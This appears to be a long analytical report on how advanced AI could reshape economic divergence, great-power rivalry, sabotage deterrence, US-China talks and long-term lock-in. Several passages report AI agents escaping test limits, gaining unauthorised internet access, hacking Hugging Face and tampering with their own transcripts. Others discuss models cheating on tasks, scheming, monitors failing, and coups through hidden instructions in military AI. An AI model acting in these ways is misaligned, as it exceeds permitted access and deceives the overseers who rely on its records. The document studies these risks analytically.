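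The measure might also understate how far behind followers are, because it compares only models that people outside the companies that made them can test. The leader may have a better model that it uses only for its own research. Some open-weight developers train their models on the answers of closed models, so they could fall behind if they lost access to those models. They could also stop publishing their work.

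A country with access to an AI model still needs computers to run it. If the United States and China had equally good AI, but the United States had 75% of the world's computing power and China had 15%, the United States could run five times as many AI workers. A poor country with hardly any data centres could download the same model but run very few copies.

### Countries that rely on cheap labour

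Low wages have helped many poor countries to industrialise, because foreign companies move factories to where workers cost less. Suppose an hour of work costs $30 in a rich country and $3 in a poor one, plus $1 for shipping. Companies save $26 an hour by producing in the poor country. If a robot in the rich country could do the same work for $2, producing there would be cheaper, and workers in the poor country would have to accept less than $1 an hour to compete.

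*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a 2020 paper by economists at the International Monetary Fund, models robots as close substitutes for workers. In the model, rich countries use more robots from the start because their wages are higher, so they benefit more when robots improve. Better robots also draw investment away from poor countries, whose output can fall for a time. If robots replace only unskilled workers, countries with many such workers can lose permanently, because their exports become cheaper relative to their imports.

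Companies could also put the robots in poor countries. Once wages no longer determine where a factory goes, cheap land, sunlight and minerals matter more, and many poor countries have plenty of all three. These countries would need reliable electricity and governments that investors trust. The owners of the robots might take most of the profits abroad.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could widen the gaps between countries after a long period in which they narrowed. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* counts 1.2 billion AI users, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But two in three people use AI in some high-income economies, compared with about 5% in many low-income ones. Some groups within a country could also fall behind. In South Asia, for example, women are up to 40% less likely than men to have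 a smartphone.

AI may help poor countries catch up by supplying skills they lack. A village without a doctor gains more from a good medical AI program than a city with several hospitals does. UNDP cites modest gains. In Mongolia, AI credit scoring has helped nearly 4,000 businesses borrow more than $70 million, or about $18,000 each. Flood forecasts in north-east India have become twice as accurate, and digital tools provide about 39 million Vietnamese farmers with current data. UNDP estimates that AI could eventually add about 2 percentage points to annual growth.

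A country that grew at 7% a year instead of 5% would be about a fifth richer after ten years, but it would still fall far behind a country that grew at 30% and expanded almost 14-fold. Poor countries could therefore repeat the experience of India between 1820 and 1950, when India's output doubled but its share of the world economy fell by almost three-quarters, though this time they would have better medicine and schooling.

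Rich countries could offset much of the loss at little cost to themselves. They now spend about 0.3% of their income on foreign aid. If their economies grew tenfold, the same percentage would equal 3% of what they produce today. But unlike displaced workers in a rich democracy, a garment worker in Bangladesh could not vote for a share of the new wealth, because AI companies pay most of their taxes in countries where she has no vote.

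## Rivalry between great powers

Unlike a poor country, which could do little to avoid falling behind, a nuclear-armed state that expected to fall permanently behind could threaten or attack its rival before the gap opened. Human-level AI could therefore lead to war even if it never gave any state the power to dominate the others, because leaders act on what they expect AI to do.

### Routes to a decisive advantage

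A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military superiority that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its opponents without affecting their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would also take away their ability to retaliate with those weapons. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival.

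AI might let a state break into its rivals' computer systems and disable them. Chan and colleagues think this could make a modest military lead decisive. They also describe how OpenAI put about 1,200 AI agents to work on isolated security tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got internet access without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that AI can carry out a complicated intrusion, but a company's servers are much easier to reach than a nuclear command system with no connection to outside networks. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, so attack and defence might speed up together. A cyber advantage would be most dangerous if one state gained it suddenly and its rivals had nothing similar.

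A state could also try to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent could use them. Submarines and mobile launchers survive by hiding, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might find them. Such an attack has to succeed almost completely. Suppose the opponent has 300 weapons and the attacker destroys each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. On average three weapons would survive, and the chance that none did would be

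0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

At 99.9% per weapon, the chance rises to 74%, which leaves about a one-in-four risk of nuclear retaliation. A flaw shared by all the weapons, such as one in the command system, would improve the attacker's odds, but the attacker would have to be sure the flaw was real.

Missile defence could intercept the few weapons that survived a first strike. If it stopped nine out of ten, an attacker that had destroyed 99% of the weapons on the ground would have a 74% chance of escaping unharmed. A first strike combined with missile defence is more worrying than either alone, but no state could test the combination at full scale before relying on it.

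*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on how dangerous the competition is. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. A threatened state can build decoys, disconnect its command systems and find ways to deliver weapons without missiles. It can also move its weapons at random, since no AI could predict a coin toss that a general makes in private. Fearon compares much of the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go, because someone can always answer a countermeasure by imagining that the AI has another power. He concedes that he has no reply to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

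Industrial output is the slowest route. The fast-growing country in the earlier example needed almost five years to reach half of world output. It could then build drones, sensors and interceptors in enormous numbers, but Fearon thinks it still could not safely invade a state able to destroy some of its cities. The weaker state would also have had years to enlarge its arsenal, which even a much smaller economy can afford.

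Fearon's case is persuasive for the first years after human-level AI, but weaker for a later period in which a century's worth of new technology might have transformed sensors and defences. He also accepts that states that began to doubt their deterrent would build more weapons, and that this arms race would itself be dangerous.

### Preventive war as a commitment problem

A preventive war is an attack by a state that expects to be weaker later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war is destructive and some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. One of his answers, which Robert Powell developed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), is that a rising state cannot commit to honouring today's division once it is strong enough to demand more.

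Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 a year. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5, and the winner would take everything from then on. War also costs each side 0.1 a year, so fighting now gives the declining state an expected 0.4 a year. From next year its chance of winning would be only 0.1. The rising state could then expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war and would concede at most 0.2. This year it might concede everything. If the later period lasts *n* years, the declining state gets

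- 0.4 × (1 + *n*) from war now, and
- at most 1 + 0.2 × *n* from peace.

War gives the rising state's rival more than peace does if the later period is longer than three years. If that period lasts ten years, for example, war yields 4.4 and peace at most 3. Both states would do better if the rising one could promise its rival between 0.4 and 0.6 a year permanently, but it would have no reason to keep the promise.

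If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, the rising state could expect 0.5 from a war and would concede up to 0.5 a year. That is more than the declining state could get by fighting, so peace is always the better choice. In general, war can be the better choice only if the chance of winning falls by more than the two sides' combined yearly losses from war, which are 0.2 here.

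This condition helps explain why nuclear weapons discourage preventive war. If a war caused each side losses worth at least half of the total, no fall in the chance of winning would be large enough to justify it. A limited attack, such as secretly damaging a rival's data centre, would not settle the dispute, but the attacker would lose so little that even a short delay in the rival's progress might justify it.

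Leaders would also be unsure how much AI would change the balance. Suppose they thought their chance of winning would fall to 0.1 with probability *q* and would otherwise stay at 0.5. The rival would concede up to 0.2 in the first case and up to 0.6 in the second. A long period of peace is then worth at most 0.2*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) a year, and war can be the better choice only if *q* is above 50%. If the rival never conceded more than its opponent's chance of winning, war could be the better choice at any *q* above 25%. Under either assumption, a government that thought such a fall very unlikely would not start a war.

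*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, reaches a similar conclusion. It sets out the variables that make preventive attacks more or less likely and applies them to human-level AI. Burdette and Demelash consider the risk fairly low, and much lower than Hendrycks and colleagues do. In his newsletter, Import AI, Jack Clark answers the RAND paper's question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He points out that experts who convince politicians of AI's importance might therefore also make an attack more likely.

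Sarah Kreps and two of her co-authors, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, worry about what leaders will believe. Mueller warns that leaders might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was technically impossible, and Brundage thinks a state that expected to lose its deterrent could feel compelled to strike first. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before human-level AI, when rivals can easily misjudge each other, and argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. This is right if better information would show that AI gives no decisive advantage. If it showed the opposite, a government that had held back because it put *q* at 20% might attack once it put *q* at 90%. Brundage objects that speed also leads companies and governments to neglect safety.

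Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for the United States to race to superintelligence also makes racing dangerous. That reason is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals that put their survival first have a strong reason to stop the leader by force. Someone who expects a small advantage avoids this problem but also has less reason to race.

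### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival trying to gain a strategic monopoly would disable the rival's project, and since every state would expect this, none would try. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position because their data centres are vulnerable.

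The threats escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage, then secretly interfere with a rival's training runs, then openly attack its computer systems. It would bomb data centres only if those steps failed, and the last step would be wider hostilities. Each side would explain its planned steps in advance to avoid misunderstandings, and would build its data centres far from cities. States would also agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable. Fortifying them would be difficult anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

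The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence has a weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can keep the peace without attacking anyone. MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, based on its own judgment about a rival's research.

That judgment depends on what the state can observe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects China to follow American projects closely, because American security is probably too weak to keep Chinese spies out. It also says that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore see a project clearly and still not recognise it as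 a threat in time.

A software-based intelligence explosion would be especially hard to detect from outside, because it could happen on existing chips in existing buildings. A state that took a few months to notice could end up years behind.

It is also unclear where the red line should be. Training a better office assistant and training a better weapons designer can involve the same chips, staff and methods. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. They suggest, as a speculative idea, that AI systems could check a facility's code on site and report only whether it was building something forbidden, without revealing trade or military secrets. Each side would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspecting AI.

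The most serious problem with mutual deterrence is escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down, but warns that companies might learn to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only effective threat left, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable.

Secret sabotage can be hard to distinguish from an accident, because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as useful cover for a saboteur, but it could also lead a government to blame an accident on its rival. Mueller adds that it is difficult to deter such attacks by threatening retaliation if the victim cannot identify the attacker.

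The historical precedents for sabotage are only partly reassuring. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on the programmes of Iran and North Korea. None of these operations set off a wider war, but North Korea built its weapons anyway, and none of the targets could retaliate with a large nuclear arsenal. The United States and China would each be sabotaging a far stronger opponent.

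Hendrycks and colleagues defend MAIM partly by comparing it with the alternatives. They think states would ignore a voluntary halt that nobody could verify, and that a government project to win the race would provoke attacks anyway. They intend the standoff to give governments time and a motive to set up inspections before anyone builds superintelligence, not to last for decades. This supports negotiating early more than it supports relying on sabotage, because the plan depends mainly on the inspections.

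Other writers want to make attacks fail. In 2026, RAND researchers proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout, under which the United States would strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or restrict it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise recommends restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. These proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on sabotage succeeding. Stronger defences make an attack less attractive, but they would also make it safer for a state to pursue the dominance its rivals fear. Resilience is therefore more stabilising if the state also gives its rivals good evidence that it is not pursuing dominance.

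### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. It did not use this monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union, which tightened its control of Eastern Europe in those years and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948. The United States responded with an airlift and also sent bombers to Britain, but the bombers were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

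America's nuclear monopoly gave it less power than it appeared to. The United States had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American voters wanted their soldiers home. Intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953, so leaders believed they had more time than they did.

Some people did call for preventive action. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for his pacifism, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, though according to other accounts he wanted to threaten it with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. In 1950 the US government considered preventive war in the policy paper NSC-68 and rejected it. In the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but again decided not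 to act.

These years are good evidence that a state can be the only one with a revolutionary weapon and still not impose its will on everyone, and that governments hesitate to start a preventive war against a large country. They are weaker evidence about AI, because fifty bombs could not help design better ones, as AI might. A government whose AI lead was growing every month might have more reason to act than President Truman did, and a government less answerable to voters might have fewer reservations.

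### Rising powers and the First World War

Germany's rivalry with Britain before 1914 is a less comforting case. The German economy was catching up with Britain's, and from 1898 Germany built a large battle fleet. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the fleet in harbour before it grew too strong. The king thought he was mad, but Germans feared such an attack, and their fear helped supporters of a larger navy. Talks in 1912 failed because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain refused. In an AI race, rumours of sabotage could plausibly help those who want to build faster.

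But the naval race did not lead directly to the war. Britain had largely won it by 1912, when Germany gave priority to its army again. In 1914 German generals worried more about Russia, which was due to complete a large army expansion around 1917, and some of them said it was better to fight soon than later. Historians disagree about how much this influenced the decision for war. To the extent that it did, the episode fits the commitment problem well, though the rising power Germany feared was Russia rather than Britain.

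In 1958 the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory, according to which war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes as powerful as the leading state. Graham Allison popularised a similar idea as the "Thucydides Trap". In his 2017 book *Destined for War* he counted 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war.

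If the 16 cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share ending in war would be 48% to 93%. They are not a random sample, and critics dispute both which rivalries Allison included and what caused the wars. The United States overtook Britain without a war, partly because Britain gave way in several disputes. Both of his cases since 1945 also ended peacefully, which is consistent with Fearon's view of nuclear weapons but could easily be chance.

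If AI let the United States pull further ahead of China, power transition theory would predict less danger, because China would be further from parity, while the logic of preventive war would predict more, because China would have a reason to act before the gap widened. The historical evidence is too weak to decide between the two theories.

### Bargains before anyone knows the winner

The best time to agree on sharing power may be before anyone knows who will have it. If two states have equal chances of winning a race in which the winner takes everything, a guaranteed half is worth as much to each as the gamble on average, and is better for a state that dislikes risk. Once one side is 95% likely to win, an equal split would give it only slightly more than half of what it could expect from racing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly says that agreements to share power are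 only feasible if people work on them before the explosion. The size of the potential gains also favours a deal. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, half of it would be fifty times today's total, and few governments would take a serious risk of losing that half to gain the other.

An early agreement doesn't remove the commitment problem, because the winner could still break it. Each side would have to stay dependent on the other, for example through shared control over the supply of chips. Brundage proposes giving access to the newest chips and large cloud services only to those who accept inspections, and punishing states or companies that break the rules with sanctions or remote deactivation of their chips. This would give the United States and its allies more influence over China than China would have over them, so China would probably want guarantees in return.

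Fear of a shared disaster can also help rivals cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game and finds that dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation. A simple example shows how large these dangers might have to be. Suppose a state values dominating its rival at 1, sharing power at 0.5, and either submitting or losing control of its AI at 0. If both states promise restraint and one secretly races, that state wins unless it loses control of its AI. Without inspections, a state would keep its promise only if it thought racing carried more than a 50% risk of losing control.

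Inspections make cheating much less attractive. If the risk of losing control is 10%, inspectors catch and stop a cheating state with probability *m*, and a state that is caught ends up with nothing, then cheating is worth 0.9 × (1 − *m*). Honesty is the better choice once *m* is above 44%. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the penalty is severe.

Even moderately reliable verification would be hard. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors would have to look into each country's economic and military secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members would make military AI recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware. Companies might join to keep access to government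 contracts and large markets. The cartel could help states judge one another's forces, but it would not reveal a civilian company that was close to superintelligence.

Brundage is more optimistic about monitoring the largest projects. Advanced chips come from a few factories and can perform only a limited number of calculations a second, so inspectors could check what most chips had been doing and try to reduce the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute". The remainder would have to be very small. Just 5% of the world's AI chips would have the computing power of about 855,000 Nvidia H100s, and more efficient software would let a cheating state do more with those chips each year. He also points out that past arms control agreements took years to research and negotiate.

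The closest historical parallel is the Baruch Plan, under which the United States offered in 1946 to hand atomic weapons over to international control once an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Neither side wanted a nuclear war, but the talks failed because each distrusted the other and feared that moving first would leave it at a disadvantage.

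### Calls for restraint and US-China talks in 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower AI development. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. No company can take the other two steps alone, and a slowdown that left out China would be hard to defend in Washington.

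The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They later discussed AI as part of their trade negotiations for the first time, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. When Xi Jinping visited the United States shortly afterwards, both countries announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one says "AI".

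The White House gave no date for opening the channel, and the announcements left unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reported on 11 November that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, still described the channel as being set up. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

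Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent mentioned no means of checking compliance, and "involvement" could describe an officer who approves an AI's recommendation in seconds. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The leaders also promised an action plan for stable relations, but China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable, according to HeadTopics'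 *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to AsiaOne, Bessent considers American technological leadership the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

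A channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even without an agreement to slow AI development. If AI agents escaped from an American company's tests and broke into a Chinese ministry, China might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation if the company noticed the escape and China believed the warning. The channel would help much less against a deliberate bid for dominance, because the state responsible would have every reason to hide it. As of early December, the talks had produced no announced limit on AI development. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with their tariff dispute still unsettled.

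## Which period settles the long-term outcome

A treaty or a war between great powers affects the long-term future only if its consequences last. Permanent loss of control over AI is the clearest example of a lasting consequence, so many researchers think the long-term outcome depends almost entirely on whether people keep control. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the effects of some later decisions could last just as long, and that people can't leave all of those decisions to aligned AI.

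### The case for the transition

If a misaligned superintelligence took over, people could no longer tax companies, divide up resources in space or protect digital minds, so any preparation for those problems would be wasted. If people had a superintelligence they could trust, it would handle the same problems far better than anyone can today. A few lawyers working on space law now might finish several reports before human-level AI arrives, while a million AI lawyers could do tens of thousands of years of work in a month.

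Control is also the one problem that people cannot leave to an aligned superintelligence, because they must solve it before they can have one. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over AI research, people could lose both the opportunity to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also corrupt the successors it helps build. The long-term outcome might then depend on the first few months after a company automates its AI research.

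*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, is more hopeful about control. It describes the faults of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat on a task or break rules to finish it, but it does not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Developers can therefore use one AI to monitor another without expecting the two to conspire. The essay cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with reasoning so long that a summary of it ran to 125 pages. Models can therefore already carry out long plans, yet they show no clear signs of scheming.

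The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against relying on this. OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another and, according to Chan and colleagues, also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. Monitoring by AI would fail if the monitors did the same. The essay accepts that scheming could still emerge in more capable systems.

### Problems that cannot wait for aligned AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that much work should wait. Besides drug discovery, they give the examples of nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping people's preferences, which will probably arrive late in a technology explosion. They would still like a few people to become experts in these subjects now, in case the subjects affect more urgent problems.

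Other problems could arrive before AI can help with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples. AI could disrupt public debate before anyone has AI good enough to help govern it, or a group could use moderately capable AI to take over a government. That group would then control any superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power.

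Some opportunities also close early. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and these might last as long as the Outer Space Treaty has. But such precedents are among their weaker examples. That treaty may have lasted because hardly anyone could profit from breaking it, and an industrial explosion would let more actors profit from doing so.

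Institutions are often slow to change. Political leaders usually serve for years, and replacing a company's chief executive can take months or longer. If an intelligence explosion lasted one year, most of the people in charge at the start would still be in charge at the end, and they would have little time to learn anything new, however good their AI advisers were. Agreements to share power within a country, like bargains between states, are easier to reach before anyone knows who will hold that power. Almost all Americans would now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who later saw a chance to join such a group might change their minds.

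Early choices also affect who gets help from AI, and what kind. In 2025 American and British officials who did sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Secure systems and simpler purchasing rules could let them get good advice from AI months earlier, which would matter a great deal if AI made years' worth of progress in those months. Developers also decide how AI behaves towards the people it advises. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if its developer has told it to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional.

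The main weakness in leaving later problems to aligned AI is that it will solve them well only if its users want it to and are willing to take its advice.

The best way to prepare for some problems may be to delay them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests postponing decisions about space, making any new form of global governance explicitly temporary, and slowing the intelligence explosion. That would give people more time to use AI before they had to decide.

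### Seizure of power by a small group

A coup normally needs many people, any of whom might expose it. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is about 5%. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only five people, the chance would be 86%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, citing a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describe several ways to seize power besides a ruler replacing soldiers and officials with obedient machines. An engineer could hide instructions in a military AI so that it secretly obeyed someone else. A foreign state could hack an automated army to disable its weapons or take control of them. A leading AI company might build its own robot army. A government could probably notice the factories needed for a robot army, whereas hidden instructions would require very few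 people and leave little evidence.

The group might not need force. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with exclusive or secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. They note that existing checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think everyone else. If similar AI spread quickly, opponents could use it to defend themselves. But even the four-month lag of open-weight models could be a large disadvantage during an intelligence explosion.

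As a safeguard, MacAskill and Moorhouse favour AI that refuses to help anyone seize power, even by legal means. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that relying on this is unwise. A human official can go home, read the news and realise that an order is part of a coup, but an AI on a classified network may see only its own small task. Armies will also demand systems that follow predictable rules. The essay argues instead for giving AI to courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens so that they can watch the government. An AI monitor could read millions of secret documents, report any wrongdoing and then have its memory erased.

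Using both refusals and monitoring would be safer than choosing between them, because they fail in different situations. Refusals stop working once someone can retrain the model, and monitoring is useless if everyone who receives the reports is part of the plot.

### How AI could make a regime last

A group that seized power would settle the long-term outcome only if its rule, or the effects of its rule, lasted. Researchers use the term *lock-in* for a development that becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of society as becoming locked in at a given moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Under this definition, society can keep changing after lock-in, but within a narrower range of possibilities.

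Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarises how a dominant power could use AI to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AI authority over the army and police, or builds military and police robots that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
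4. It regularly reloads the original AI to check that the working copies have kept their goals as they learned.

The first, third and fourth steps are mainly technical. Storing copies is already easy, since a trained model is a set of files. Training an AI that reliably keeps one goal is well beyond current methods, and the original would also have to judge situations that its makers never imagined. The second step is political, because somebody must be powerful enough to give the AI this authority, and everyone else must accept it or be unable to resist.

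A ruler who cannot align AI cannot safely use it to preserve a regime, so lock-in by people is most likely if developers have solved alignment. That is also when people are most likely to keep control of AI. If developers have not solved alignment, a misaligned AI might use similar methods to preserve its own goals. The claim that people could never recover from an AI takeover therefore also depends on some form of lock-in.

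History gives good reason to doubt that any regime can last forever. Past regimes fell for several reasons, and AI would not remove all of them:

| Cause of collapse | Example | What advanced AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler died | Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, but Spain held free elections within two years of Franco's death | Rulers could live much longer or leave power to an AI with their values |
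| Armed forces disobeyed | Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament in August 1991 | Aligned machines would not desert |
| Foreign enemies won a war | Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945 | Little, unless the regime ruled the world or had unbeatable defences |
| New ideas or technology upset the old order | Printing helped to spread the Reformation | More upheaval at first, perhaps less once most discoveries had been made |

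*Persistent Path-Dependence* adds that lock-in could happen without a dictator. Moral views have changed partly because children don't fully share their parents' values. If most new minds were AI systems, people could design them to hold the prevailing views. People might also alter their own minds so that they could never abandon a religion or a political party.

Preserving anything for a very long time requires an extremely low risk of failure. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has less than a 2% chance of lasting 200 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. But the risk could decline over time. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. If a yearly risk of 2% halved every 20 years, for example,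 the regime would have about a 56% chance of never falling.

Nobody knows whether the risk would fall that fast. *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but gives no evidence that history will settle. Even *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post from a series arguing that this century may be the most important in history, calls the series' main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". A regime lasting centuries is much more plausible than one lasting billions of years.

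### Early claims in space

Davidson suggests that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in the solar system. *How to Make the Future Better* says a single company could do the same. Either would be hard to dislodge, because anyone who followed would first have to lift equipment out of Earth's gravity.

Other stars would provide far more resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. Sending a one-kilogram probe to every one of these galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy in total than the sun emits in a minute. They think settlers could defend a star system fairly easily, for instance with clouds of dust that would destroy an attacker arriving at such speeds. If so, the first owners might keep their stars indefinitely.

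A rival that launched its probes thousands of years later could still reach distant galaxies first if its probes were faster. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would take about 25,000 years longer to reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, than one travelling at 99.99%. An early start would be a much greater advantage inside the solar system and among nearby stars.

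MacAskill and Moorhouse propose rules that would take effect only when needed, such as when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They also suggest that countries ban missions beyond the solar system until there is broad international agreement. Waiting would lose little of the billions of years for which people could use the stars. But a ban would have to stop every launch, since nobody could intercept a probe already travelling at close to the speed of light.

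### Comparing control with what follows

The importance of keeping control depends partly on how good the future would be if people kept it. A simple way to compare the two is

outcome = *p* × *v*,

where *p* is the chance that people keep control and *v* is the share of achievable value they then realise. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.2, so the expected outcome is 0.16. Raising *v* by five percentage points adds 0.04, while raising *p* by five points adds only 0.01.

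This is a version of the model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), where catastrophe includes human extinction and other near-total losses of value as well as loss of control. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts the chance of avoiding such catastrophes at more than 80% and the value of the future afterwards at less than 10% of the best feasible. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the best feasible value, and achieving the best feasible future whenever humanity survived would add 72%. He concludes only that improving the future is about as important as survival, not that it should come first, because progress on it may be harder.

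One extra point of *p* is worth *v*, and one extra point of *v* is worth *p*. Control is therefore the better target, point for point, whenever *p* is smaller than *v*:

| Assumption | *p* | *v* | Gain from five points on *p* | Gain from five points on *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| People will probably lose control | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Aligned AI solves most later problems | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.040 |

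The second row is close to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, and the third is close to the hope that aligned AI will take care of everything else. Someone could therefore favour working on control either because they were very pessimistic about alignment or because they were very optimistic about what would follow.

Raising *v* by a point could also take far more effort than raising *p* by a point. With *p* at 0.8 and *v* at 0.2, control is the better target if the same work would raise *p* more than four times as much as *v*. This may well be the case, because a company can pay for alignment research alone, while rules on space or the rights of digital minds need agreement from many governments. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* also says that work in neglected areas looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away, since a new field takes years to produce results. The forecasters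 who give roughly even odds of human-level AI before 2028 therefore have less reason to start such work.

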